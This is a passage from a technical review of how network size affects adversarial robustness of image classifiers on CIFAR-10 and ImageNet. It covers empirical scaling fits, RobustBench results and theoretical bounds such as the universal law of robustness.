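A/p*^α · (ω_p^(−α) − 1) = B/n*^β · (1 − ω_n^(−β))

The left side is the loss added by shrinking the network, and the right side is the loss removed by adding data. Dividing by B/n*^β and using the ratio β/α gives

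ω_n = (1 − (ω_p^(−α) − 1) · β/α)^(−1/β)

Training compute changes by a factor of ω_p × ω_n. The following values use α = 0.24 and β = 0.23.

| Network size relative to the best size | Images needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.3 times | 1.14 times |
| 1/4 | 7.9 times | 2.0 times |
| 1/8 | 67 times | 8.4 times |
| 1/16 | about 29,000 times | about 1,800 times |
| 1/20 | no amount is enough | – |

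Bartoldson and colleagues put the extra compute for halving a network at about 10%. The rounded exponents give 14%, which is still cheap. But the cost rises very quickly after that, because the data term can only fall to zero. The number of images becomes infinite when the bracket in the formula reaches zero, which happens at

ω_p = (1 + α/β)^(−1/α) = (1 + 0.24/0.23)^(−1/0.24) ≈ 0.051

A network about one twentieth of the best size has a size term as large as the best network's size and data terms combined. Smaller networks cannot reach the best network's loss with any amount of data. With the exponents of the alternative formula, this minimum size is 4.6% of the best size.

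A network needs at least about 4 million parameters to match the robustness of the 79-million-parameter network, however much data it is trained on. ResNet-18, with 11.17 million, could match the larger network, but would need about 41 times as many images and nearly six times the compute. MobileNetV2, with 2.30 million, is too small. The minimum is lower for less robust targets, so with unlimited data MobileNetV2 could match a network of up to 45 million parameters trained on the best amount of data for its size.

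### Why the fit is weakest for small networks

All eight networks in the fit are WideResNets, and the smallest has 6 million parameters, 2.6 times as many as MobileNetV2. Any figure for a phone-sized network, including the comparison with MobileNetV2, is therefore an extrapolation, and there are reasons to think it is too optimistic.

Bartoldson and colleagues excluded from the fit every network under 100 million parameters that trained on more than 10 million images with an FID below 10, because small networks underfitted these larger and better datasets. Their 6-million-parameter network, for instance, had a higher loss than the formula predicts when it trained on many images. The rule removes 12 of the 40 runs behind the main constants. Putting them back changes α only from 0.24 to 0.25, which is some reassurance. But the formula adds the size and data terms, so it cannot represent small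 networks benefiting less from additional data. If they do, the true floor is higher than one twentieth.

Results from other researchers suggest the same. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers maintained by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes three networks from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), all trained on generated images. Under AutoAttack, the network with 267 million parameters has 66.10% robust accuracy, the one with 36 million has 63.38%, and a variant of ResNet-18 has 58.50%. The size term predicts a drop of 2.9 points from the first to the second, close to the actual 2.7. From the second to the third, it predicts a drop of 2.5 points, but the actual drop is 4.9. Part of the difference may come from ResNet-18's design, because it is not a WideResNet.

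### A fit with much less data

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about scale. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, with 36 to 266 million parameters, and varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the length of training. Some runs also used 1 million generated images. They sorted the runs by total training compute, kept the most robust one in each of 19 ranges, and fitted

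robust accuracy = C × (compute)^0.01

An exponent of 0.01 means that ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by 1.023. For a network at 60%, that is a gain of 1.4 points. The fit has an R² of 0.76 and covers a hundredfold range of compute.

Compute here includes longer training and stronger training attacks as well as model size, so the exponent does not isolate the effect of size. A formula of this kind also cannot plateau, although this makes little difference over a hundredfold range. The results depend heavily on implementation details. When Debenedetti and colleagues repeated a published recipe for a WideResNet-70-16, they got 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58%, and careful checking didn't close the gap. This 3.7-point difference is larger than the 2.8 points their formula predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. They ran each setting only once, so they had no confidence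 intervals.

They trained a model to predict robust accuracy from each run's settings, and the most useful inputs were the use of generated images, the choice of loss, and the number of parameters. In runs with generated images, model size mattered more and the other choices mattered less. This fits the underfitting that Bartoldson and colleagues saw in small networks on large datasets.

### Correlations across published models

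Another way to relate size to robustness is to compare models that already exist. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, took 36 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, and measured each one's attack success rate. This is the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after an attack. Across the models,

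attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(p)

so a model with ten times the parameters had a rate 13.4 points lower.

Unlike PGD, the attacks do not use the model's gradients or have a perturbation budget. The rate is an average over six categories: random changes in colour and brightness, two families of geometric patterns laid over the image, manipulated objects, common corruptions such as noise and blur, and artistic renderings of the same kinds of object. Zimmerli and colleagues say that future work should test whether the trend holds for gradient-based attacks. There is good reason to doubt that it would without adversarial training. An ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 that RobustBench includes for comparison has 36 million parameters and 94.78% clean accuracy, but 0.00% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

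Correlations across published models are also weaker evidence than sweeps, because nobody varied size on its own. Larger models tend to have more training data, and the correlation between the two is 0.59 among these 36 models. Zimmerli and colleagues tried to separate them with a formula that includes both, which gives a reduction of 12.5 points for ten times the parameters and only 0.5 for ten times the data. But models also differ in architecture, training method and how carefully their data was chosen, which the formula leaves out. The DINOv2 family, trained on a carefully selected set of 142 million images, did better than many models with far more data. Most of these factors are constant within that family, and its larger models were also more robust, which is better evidence for an effect of size than the overall trend.

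### The best robust accuracies in 2026

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers are still large. In May 2026, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters ranked first on RobustBench, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on 500 million images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first.

Some sources, including *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, give a higher record of 75.28%. This figure comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modified the same network after training by replacing every internal feature value close to its average with the average itself. This adds almost nothing to the network's size. However, Croce and colleagues list the modified network at 73.10%, slightly below the original's 73.71%. A likely reason is that the modification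 makes the gradient zero wherever it replaces a value, which can make gradient-based attacks look weaker than they are, and RobustBench accepts results from stronger attacks than AutoAttack. The safer figure to use is therefore 73.71%.

On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the highest robust accuracy that Bunzel reports is 62.12%, with 78.80% clean accuracy. The model is a Swin-L, a transformer with about 197 million parameters, and it uses the same modification. The previous best, without the modification, was 59.56%. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

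The table gives the highest CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench for several common networks.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 | 87.35% | 58.50% |

The networks differ in training as well as size, so the table does not show the effect of size alone. The list has no MobileNet, but it includes a WideResNet-28-4, the same design as the smallest network in the scaling fit, at 41.44%. That result dates from 2020, before most of the methods behind the higher entries.

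## Theorem: fitting data smoothly takes about n times d parameters

Scaling fits are least reliable for small networks, and both scaling fits and size sweeps show only what particular training runs achieved. A theorem can cover every setting of a network's weights, including settings that no training method would find. In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke proved that, under certain assumptions, a smooth function that closely fits n noisy examples of dimension d needs on the order of n × d parameters, about d times as many as a function that need not be smooth. For CIFAR-10, n × d is 154 million, which is 67 times the number of parameters in MobileNetV2. How much this matters for small image classifiers depends on the assumptions and on constants that the n × d estimate leaves out.

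### The two-layer conjecture

The idea began with two-layer networks, which have the form

f(x) = a₁ψ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_mψ(w_m·x + b_m)

Each of the m neurons computes a weighted sum of the d input values, adds a bias, and applies a fixed function ψ, such as ReLU. The output is a weighted sum of the results. The network has m(d + 2) parameters, or roughly md.

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2021) considered n random inputs on the unit sphere, each labelled +1 or −1 by a coin flip. No rule connects the inputs to their labels, so a network can only memorise them. They conjectured that, with high probability, every two-layer network with m neurons that memorises the labels has a Lipschitz constant K of at least a constant times √(n/m), however large its weights are.

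On the order of n/d ReLU neurons are enough to memorise the data if the fit doesn't have to be smooth. For 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, that is about 16 neurons. Keeping K near 1 would take about one neuron per image, or 50,000 neurons and 154 million parameters.

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proved only parts of this, listed in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (Dohmatob, 2021). One is a weaker bound, √(d/m), when the network has few neurons and there are at least d examples. Another bounds the sum over neurons of |a| times the length of w, instead of K. That sum is never smaller than K, so a lower bound on it does not give a lower bound on K.

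### The universal law

Bubeck and Sellke proved a version for almost any family of functions described by p parameters, including deep networks. Let σ² be the noise level, the average variance of the label among identical inputs. The best possible predictor has an average squared error of σ², because it cannot foresee the noise. Now suppose that a function f does better than this on the training set by a fit margin η:

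average of (f(x) − y)² over the training set ≤ σ² − η

Then, with high probability over the choice of training data, every such f in the family has

K ≥ (η/σ) · √(nd/p), up to constant and logarithmic factors

Solving for p gives p ≥ (η/σ)² · nd/K². Halving the Lipschitz constant K quadruples the minimum number of parameters. If K is about 1 and the training error is well below the noise level, p must be at least about nd.

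A weight that a convolutional layer reuses at many positions counts as one parameter. For a network with D layers, the general bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)). Taken literally, this bound favours depth over width, which would agree with the finding that deep, narrow networks are slightly more robust than wide, shallow ones. But the factor D almost disappears if the layers' weight matrices are of moderate size, so Bubeck and Sellke leave the role of depth open.

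### Isoperimetry, label noise and bounded weights

Isoperimetry is the assumption that a smooth function of the input takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. Formally, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant K and every t,

P( |f(x) − mean of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −d·t² / (2cK²) )

where c is a constant. This holds for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere or cube, and for Gaussian inputs, if they are scaled to have a length of about 1. For example, the first coordinate of a point on the unit sphere is a function with K = 1. Its values range from −1 to 1, but in 3,072 dimensions its typical size is 1/√3,072, or 0.018. The law also covers mixtures of such distributions, which is useful for images that fall into separate classes.

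Real photographs do not fill the space of possible images evenly and probably lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law still applies with d replaced by this effective dimension, and they prove it for some surfaces that are curved enough.

The noise level σ² must be positive. Without noise, the family might contain a small, smooth function that fits every label, and no lower bound on p would be possible. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the examples in the most-cited datasets have wrong or inaccurate labels. If 3.3% of ±1 labels flip at random, σ² is 4 × 0.033 × 0.967 = 0.128. The largest possible margin is then η = 0.128, and η/σ is at most 0.36.

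The third assumption is that no weight is larger than some polynomial in n and d. Without this limit, a family with one parameter could contain a smooth fit for every dataset, because a single real number with unlimited digits can encode an entire list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that does this with a parameter as large as 2^(2^d). In practice the assumption is harmless, because computers store each weight in a few bytes.

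### The proof, step by step

The argument is simplest for random ±1 labels that f has to fit exactly.

The argument starts with one function f that does not depend on the data. If its mean is zero or below, f(x) = +1 requires a deviation of at least 1 from the mean, which isoperimetry makes very unlikely. If the mean is above zero, the same is true of f(x) = −1. So for one of the two labels, the chance that f gives that value on a random image is at most 2·exp(−d/(2cK²)). With d = 3,072, K = 5 and c = 1, this is about 4 in 10²⁷.

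About half the images have the label that f rarely produces, and the images are independent. The chance that f fits all of them is therefore the small probability raised to the power n/2, which is exp(−nd/K²), ignoring constants.

A network can represent many functions, and one of them may fit by luck. The union bound limits this: the chance that at least one of N functions fits is at most N times the chance for a single function, or

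N · exp(−nd/K²) = exp(log N − nd/K²)

This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/K².

The remaining step is to count the functions. There are infinitely many because the weights vary continuously, but a small change in the weights changes the outputs only slightly. We can therefore check a finite set of weight settings, called a net, that comes close to all the others. Let W be the greatest distance between two weight settings, and J the most that the output can change per unit change in the weights. A net of at most (1 + 60WJ/η)^p points is enough, so log N is at most p log(1 + 60WJ/η). Setting this equal to nd/K² gives K ≈ √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor. Because W appears only inside the logarithm, even quite large weights have little effect on this estimate.

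For an approximate fit, Bubeck and Sellke split each label into y = g(x) + z, where g(x) is the best prediction and z is the noise. Expanding the square gives

average (f − y)² = average z² + 2 · average z(g − f) + average (g − f)²

The first term is close to σ², the average of z·g is close to zero, and the last term cannot be negative. An error of σ² − η is therefore possible only if f follows the noise closely enough that the average of z·f(x) is at least η/4. For a fixed smooth function, f(x) differs from its mean by only about K/√d, so the average of z·f(x) over n images is typically around σK/√(nd). Requiring this average to reach η/4 leads to the factor η/σ in the law.

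### Storing the training set as parameters

The bound is tight, apart from constants and logarithms, because a simple function reaches it. In high dimensions, random points on a unit sphere are almost certainly at least 1 apart, as long as n is not exponentially large in d. The function has a bump of radius 1/2 around each training input, with height +1 or −1 to match the label, and is zero elsewhere. The bumps do not overlap, and each goes from its full height to 0 over a distance of 1/2, which is a slope of 2, so the function fits every label with K = 2.

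Its parameters are the n training inputs and their labels, which total n(d + 1) numbers, or 153.65 million for CIFAR-10.

Smaller versions of the construction give the rest of the curve by projecting every input onto p/n dimensions, so that each takes only p/n numbers to store. This shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about √(nd/p), so the bumps have to be steeper by the same factor. With ResNet-18's 11.17 million parameters, each image gets 223 numbers and the bumps are 3.7 times as steep. The construction works until p/n falls to around log n.

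Such a function is useless as a classifier, since it outputs zero for any image unlike those in its training set. The construction shows only that nobody can improve the bound in general. Having nd parameters also doesn't guarantee smoothness. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) describes 2023 results by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. In the first, training adjusts only the last layer and leaves the others random, and the network stays fragile at every size. In the second, which treats the network as linear in its weights, suitable activation functions give robustness once p reaches about nd.

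### CIFAR-10 with 2 to 267 million parameters

The table gives √(nd/p) for the four reference networks, with n = 50,000 and constants omitted. The third column sets d to 3,072, the number of colour values in an image. Nobody knows the right effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet, so the last column uses 40 for CIFAR-10. They also allow values up to 150 for MNIST, because data that occupy a smaller region behave as if they had more dimensions.

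| Network | Parameters (millions) | d = 3,072 | d = 150 | d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.30 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.17 | 3.7 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46.2 | 1.8 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

At the full dimension, nd/p is below 1 only for the largest network. At d = 40, it is below 1 for all four, and a network needs only 2 million parameters to reach nd/p = 1. Whether nd/p is below 1 for a phone-sized network therefore depends almost entirely on the value of d, which researchers can only estimate.

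The estimate also depends on which value of K counts as robust, because the required number of parameters falls with the square of K. The theorem scales inputs so that a typical one has a length of about 1. CIFAR-10's colour values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, so a typical image lies about 0.25 × √3,072 = 13.9 from the average image. A budget of 8/255 allows a change with a Euclidean length of at most 1.74, which is 1.74/13.9 = 0.125 on the theorem's scale. If a network outputs exactly +1 or −1 on a training image and K is below 1/0.125 = 8, no allowed change to that image can flip the sign of the output. The rate then gives 154 million/64 = 2.4 million parameters, almost exactly the size of MobileNetV2, even with the full dimension of 3,072. This is a rough calculation for two classes, but it shows how much the choice of K can change the estimate, even before any constant is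 included.

### The factor of 1/512

The missing constants are large. Peter proves the law with every constant explicit:

K ≥ (η/512) · √(nd/(cQ)), where Q = p · log(48WJ/η) + log(16/δ)

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure. Bubeck and Sellke's argument gives the same factor of 1/512 with a slightly different logarithm, and Peter notes that he did not try to optimise this factor.

Even in the most favourable case, with η = 1, c = 1 and no logarithm, the guaranteed lower bound on the Lipschitz constant K is 8.2/512 = 0.016 for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 and 0.007 for ResNet-18. These bounds are uninformative because two random points on a unit sphere are about 1.4 apart, so any function that gives one +1 and the other −1 must have K of at least 2/1.4, or about 1.4.

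A cruder argument gives a better constant for the special case of random labels and an exact fit. A network with p weights of 32 bits each has at most 2^(32p) settings, so log N is at most 22.2p without using a covering net. With this bound, c = 1 and half the labels of each kind, the proof above gives K ≥ √(nd/p)/9.4 when p is much larger than n. For MobileNetV2 this lower bound is 0.87, still less than 1.4.

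The explicit bound also has a maximum. Peter proves that when Q is below nη²/1024, almost certainly no function in the family fits below the noise level, so there are no functions for the law to constrain. Substituting Q = nη²/1024 into the bound cancels n and η and gives a maximum of √d/16 for c = 1, which is 3.5 for d = 3,072 and 0.4 for d = 40. If the effective dimension is below about 512, the guarantee is weaker than the trivial 1.4 at every network size.

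The theorem also requires enough data that nη² ≥ 4,096 · log(16/δ). For 95% confidence the right side is about 23,600, so with 50,000 images η must be at least 0.69. With 3.3% label noise, the margin η can be at most 0.128, so the condition would require about 1.45 million images. Treating CIFAR-10 as a mixture of ten classes raises the right side to about 330,000, which 50,000 images cannot satisfy.

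Only the theorem's rate is therefore useful for choosing a network of this size. It gives a reason to expect that p must grow with n, the effective dimension and 1/K², but it doesn't determine the minimum number of parameters.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Later work has removed or weakened most of the assumptions, usually at a cost in the strength of the bound.

Wu and colleagues dropped isoperimetry. For any distribution of inputs of length at most 1, in any norm, they proved

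K ≥ (η/32) · √(n/(p · log factor))

The result does not depend on the dimension d, because without isoperimetry a smooth function can vary widely across the data. Bounded inputs still limit the variation, but the exponent in the probability bound no longer grows with d. The result is weak for modern networks, since √(n/p) is below 1 whenever there are more parameters than images. For MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, √(n/p) is 0.15, or less than 0.005 when multiplied by the factor of 1/32.

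Wu and colleagues suggest that about n parameters may be enough on general data, and recommend networks of about the same scale as the dataset. They say this matches experience, in which networks of about a million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10. But a weaker lower bound does not show that smaller networks are enough. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the simple ResNet still had a high loss on its attacked training images.

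They also proved a bound of order η·n^(1/d) for functions with any number of parameters. As more points crowd into a bounded space, points with different labels get closer together, so any function that fits them must be steeper. This effect matters only when n is exponentially large in d. On CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is 1.004.

The original conjecture about two-layer networks was still open because it allows weights of any size. Wu and colleagues describe their result as confirming it for weights of bounded size, but they count parameters where the conjecture counts neurons. A neuron has about d weights, so their bound is smaller than the conjectured one by a factor of about √d. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and every other continuous activation made of straight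 pieces. The proof counts functions instead of weight settings. Each ReLU neuron puts a crease in the function along a flat surface, where the slope jumps. Creases on different surfaces cannot cancel, and the slope of a function with Lipschitz constant K cannot jump by more than 2K. A smooth function therefore has only mild creases, however large the weights, and a finite set of functions is enough to approximate all such functions. The version without the logarithm is still open, as is the case of general activation functions, except for very narrow networks.

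Bubeck and Sellke worked mainly with squared error and a single output, whereas image classifiers have one output per class and usually train on cross-entropy. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extended the law to all Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes both squared error and cross-entropy. For these losses the best prediction is the average label given the input, so fitting below the noise level has a clear meaning. Their bound is smaller by a factor equal to the number of outputs, which is ten for CIFAR-10. For squared error, Peter reduces this factor to the square root of the number of outputs, or about 3.2 for CIFAR-10, and removes it when the label noise does not depend on the input.

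Peter's other three extensions concern the data:

- Inputs may have heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, provided that Q is at most 61n. For CIFAR-10 this limits p to about 790,000, which excludes all four reference networks. Peter proves that some limit of this kind is necessary.
- In a mixture, the average of the components' constants c replaces the worst one.
- The examples may depend on one another, as in a Markov chain, where each depends on the one before.

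All of these leave the rate √(nd/p) unchanged. They make it more credible that the rate is not a product of idealised assumptions, but they don't improve the constants.

### The comparison with MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the MNIST size sweep of Mądry and colleagues, but called the comparison highly speculative. If the effective dimension d of MNIST is between 15 and 150, nd is about 1 million to 10 million parameters. This overlaps the upper part of the sweep, in which robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and the largest network had about 3 million. The older rule of thumb, one parameter per training example, gives only tens of thousands.

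This is less impressive than it looks, because the effective dimension is uncertain, so the prediction covers a tenfold range. Using all 784 pixels as the dimension would give 47 million parameters. Experiments by Liu and colleagues also showed that the jump at 200,000 parameters depends on the training schedule, whereas the law is about what networks can represent.

ImageNet has 14 million images with about 200,000 values each, and Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000. Multiplying the number of images by this dimension gives 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the largest robustly trained networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that the lack of good robust ImageNet models might be due only to the networks being too small.

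The estimated number of parameters depends heavily on the dataset size and the effective dimension. Robustness experiments normally use the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, which has a little over a million images, and that alone lowers the estimate about tenfold. With an effective dimension of 40, the value cited in the paper for ImageNet, even 14 million images require only 560 million parameters. Since the paper appeared, a network with about 197 million parameters has reached roughly 60% robust accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations of size 4/255. This result neither confirms nor refutes the law, because nobody has measured the Lipschitz constant that such accuracy requires.

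### Whether distillation can get around the law

Knowledge distillation trains a small student network to copy a large teacher, and it would be a natural way to get a small robust network. Bubeck and Sellke argue that it cannot evade the law, because the law covers every weight setting of the small network, however someone arrived at it. Choosing the small network from within the large one adds some freedom. If it keeps s nonzero weights out of p, the number of possible choices is at most p^s, which adds s · log p to the count. The bound becomes

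K ≥ (η/σ) · √(nd/(s · log p)), up to constant factors

and the teacher's size appears only inside the logarithm. (Later work has refined this version for pruned networks.)

The argument is correct, but distillation could still help a great deal. The law sets a minimum K for networks that fit below the noise level, and a small network trained in the usual way may be far above this minimum. A student also learns from the teacher's outputs, which may be smoother than the original labels. If the student never fits the noise in the original labels, the law does not constrain it.

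### Where trained networks fall outside the law

The law uses Euclidean distance, while most experiments limit the attacker in the ℓ∞ norm. A perturbation's ℓ∞ length is never greater than its Euclidean length, so a function's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is at least as large as its Euclidean one, and the law's lower bound holds for both. The bound may be very loose for the ℓ∞ constant, which can be up to √d times larger, or about 55 times for CIFAR-10. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a proper ℓ∞ version is true, because their proof works in any norm for which isoperimetry holds.

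A network with a large Lipschitz constant can also be robust in practice, since K is only the steepest slope anywhere. Dohmatob therefore measures the average squared slope over the data, and proves similar lower bounds on it for some simplified two-layer networks. Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that no such bound holds in general, since some functions fit the data with an exponentially small average slope. For example, a network might follow a smooth rule everywhere except very close to its mislabelled training images. Its K would be large, but its robust accuracy on new images would barely fall.

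The law also relates smoothness to the fit on training images, whereas robust accuracy is measured on test images. Bubeck and Sellke assume that good robust accuracy implies both a small training error and a small K, but they call the real relationship an open problem. Other proofs bound robust generalisation directly.

For small networks, the most important condition is that training error falls below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law doesn't apply if training stops once the error reaches that level, and they cite the benefits of early stopping for adversarially trained networks as support. Small networks often never get their error that low. Of the two CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples, only the wide one plausibly fits the noise. The small one has low robust accuracy for some other reason.

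Training on generated images departs from the law in a different way, because the law's n counts only examples that the network has fitted below the noise level. The RobustBench leader has 366 million parameters and 500 million training images. If it had fitted the noise in all of them, the rate would give √(nd/p) = 65, eight times the value for MobileNetV2 on the original data. But the networks in the scaling study of Bartoldson and colleagues saw nearly every image only once, so they had little chance to memorise individual labels. Their fitted formula, in which more data always lowers the loss, therefore does not conflict with the law, in which more data raises the minimum K.

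## Other proofs: memorising, generalising, and cases where size hurts

The law of robustness limits how smooth a small network can be if it fits noisy labels, but it doesn't establish how smoothness relates to robust accuracy on new images. Other proofs address robust classification more directly. Several show that robustness can take more parameters than ordinary accuracy, in one case exponentially more. Others show that some models become less robust as they grow.

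### Robust fitting and the VC dimension

In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019), Gao, Cai and colleagues compared the capacity needed to fit n labelled points with the capacity needed to fit them robustly. They measured capacity by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of classifiers, which is the largest m for which the family can label some set of m points in all 2^m possible ways. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3, because they can produce all eight labellings of a triangle's corners, but any four points have at least one labelling that no line can produce.

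A family of classifiers that can fit every labelling of n points has VC dimension at least n. Some four-layer networks can do this with on the order of n parameters, and their VC dimension is at most on the order of n log n. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, n log n is about 540,000.

Robust fitting is stricter than ordinary fitting because, for any n points more than 2ε apart and any labels for them, the family must contain a classifier that gives the right label everywhere within Euclidean distance ε of each point. Gao and colleagues proved that such a family has VC dimension at least about nd/2, which is 76.8 million for CIFAR-10.

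The proof constructs nd/2 points that the family can label in every possible way. The points form n/2 clusters whose centres are at least 6ε apart. Each cluster has d points, each shifted a tiny distance from the centre along a different axis. Points in the same cluster are much closer together than 2ε, so the assumption about the family does not apply to them directly. For any choice of labels, a flat surface through a cluster's centre separates its positive points from its negative ones, because each point is shifted along its own axis. On each side of this surface, a ball of radius ε can contain all the points on that side, because the ball is so much larger than the cluster that its boundary is almost flat at that scale. The n balls do not overlap, so their centres are far enough apart for the assumption to apply. Some classifier in the family therefore labels every ball correctly, including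 all nd/2 points inside them.

A network's VC dimension can be larger than its number of parameters. For a ReLU network with W weights and H layers, it is at most of order HW log W. For MobileNetV2, with 2.30 million parameters and roughly 50 layers, this bound is 1.7 billion, ignoring constant factors, which is more than 20 times the required VC dimension of 76.8 million. The theorem therefore does not rule out a network of this size. If the number of layers can grow with the number of weights, the bound grows to about W², and the theorem requires only about √(nd) parameters, or 12,400 for CIFAR-10.

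Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove a lower bound of this order, √(nd), for ReLU networks. They also construct a network that classifies all n training points correctly under attack, using on the order of nd · log(d/ε) parameters plus a smaller term. With the CIFAR-10 values, this is about 1.8 billion parameters before constants, five times the size of the RobustBench leader. The minimum is unknown between 12,400 and 1.8 billion parameters, a range that includes every network in the reference table.

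The two papers also assume different things about the data. In the proof by Gao and colleagues, the balls around oppositely labelled points almost touch. The construction by Li and colleagues needs the two classes to be more than four times the perturbation budget apart, and they cite 2020 evidence that classes in real datasets are much further apart than the usual budget. The harder case, where the balls almost touch, may therefore matter little for photographs.

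### An accurate feature that an attacker can erase

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed tasks that a simple classifier can classify accurately but only a more complex one can classify robustly. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, no classifier of any size could be both accurate and robust. Nakkiran set that possibility aside for images because people seem to classify them robustly.

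In one task the label y is +1 or −1, and each of d inputs independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The simple classifiers are linear, and one that takes the sign of the sum of the inputs works well when d is large. With 40,000 inputs, the sum averages 800 in the direction of y, with a standard deviation of 200, so it has the wrong sign about 3 times in 100,000. Random noise of up to 0.5 on each input barely changes this, because the noise mostly cancels out. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.5 can push them all the same way and shift the sum by 20,000.

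Using fewer inputs reduces both the damage from an attack and the accuracy. The sum of 100 inputs gives the right label about 58% of the time, but almost never under attack. A change of 0.5 cannot flip a single input, but that input is right only 51% of the time. Nakkiran proved that this trade-off holds for every linear classifier that adds up a subset of the inputs.

Rounding each input to +1 or −1 before adding removes the trade-off, since an attacker with a budget below 1 cannot change the rounded values. A convolutional network needs very little capacity to do this because it can apply the same rounding filter to every input, much as the MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues learned to threshold pixels. In this example, linear classifiers are too simple, but a very small network is enough.

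Nakkiran's other construction makes the gap exponential. Let z be a string of n random bits, and let g be a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every such string in a way that no fast algorithm can predict better than by guessing. A randomly chosen g almost certainly has this property. The input is

x = (ε · g(z), z), with label y = g(z)

A classifier that reads only the first number is perfectly accurate on unperturbed inputs, but that number is either 0 or ε, so an attacker with budget ε can turn one into the other. The remaining numbers still determine the label under attack, because a small change to a bit does not hide its value, but using them requires computing g, which takes time exponential in n. Any faster classifier, including every network of moderate size, is wrong about half the time under attack.

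The first number stands out in this version, so Nakkiran also gave a version in which every input looks like random noise between 0 and 1. The label is stored in a gap of 2ε between the inputs in each of many pairs, and each bit of z is stored in a gap of 0.5 between the inputs in another pair. The attacker can close the small gaps but not the large ones.

Nakkiran acknowledges that functions this hard are unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests taking g to be hard only for networks of some bounded size. The constructions therefore prove that limited capacity can prevent robustness, but not that it does so on CIFAR-10. They do give a plausible account of ordinary training, and *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) proves a theorem along the same lines, in which a network that minimises its training loss uses simple features that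 are easy to fit and neglects complex robust ones.

### Unseen data and a bound exponential in d

Robust generalisation requires more than fitting a training set robustly, because the network must be correct near every image it might be given, not only near the n training points. Li and colleagues proved that this can require a number of parameters exponential in the input dimension d.

The obstacle is not that robust classifiers fail to exist. If two classes A and B are at least 2s apart, the function

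f(x) = (distance from x to B − distance from x to A) / (distance from x to A + distance from x to B)

has the right sign everywhere within s of either class, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/s. The difficulty is representing such a function with a network of reasonable size.

For classes that are merely far apart, even ordinary classification can require exponentially many parameters, because the classes may have arbitrarily complicated shapes. Li and colleagues therefore studied data that a flat surface can separate. On such data, a linear classifier can reach an error rate of at most β with on the order of d/β² examples, so ordinary generalisation is easy.

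Their hard example is simplest to picture in three dimensions, as a 15 × 15 grid of points on a horizontal plane, with each point then moved up or down by a minute amount. The raised points form class A and the lowered points class B, so the plane separates the classes perfectly. However small the attacker's budget, the movements can be made smaller, so that the attacker can push any point back onto the plane. A robust classifier then has to know from a point's position in the grid whether it started above or below. Because the directions follow no pattern, the classifier has to store all 225 of them.

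In d dimensions the grid has K^(d−1) points, where K is 1/(2s) rounded down. If networks with M parameters could handle every pattern of ups and downs, a single network with about M³ parameters could imitate all of them by changing its weights. It could then label the grid in every possible way, so its VC dimension would be at least K^(d−1). A network with M³ parameters has a VC dimension of at most about M⁶, which gives

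M ≥ K^((d−1)/6), up to constants and logarithms

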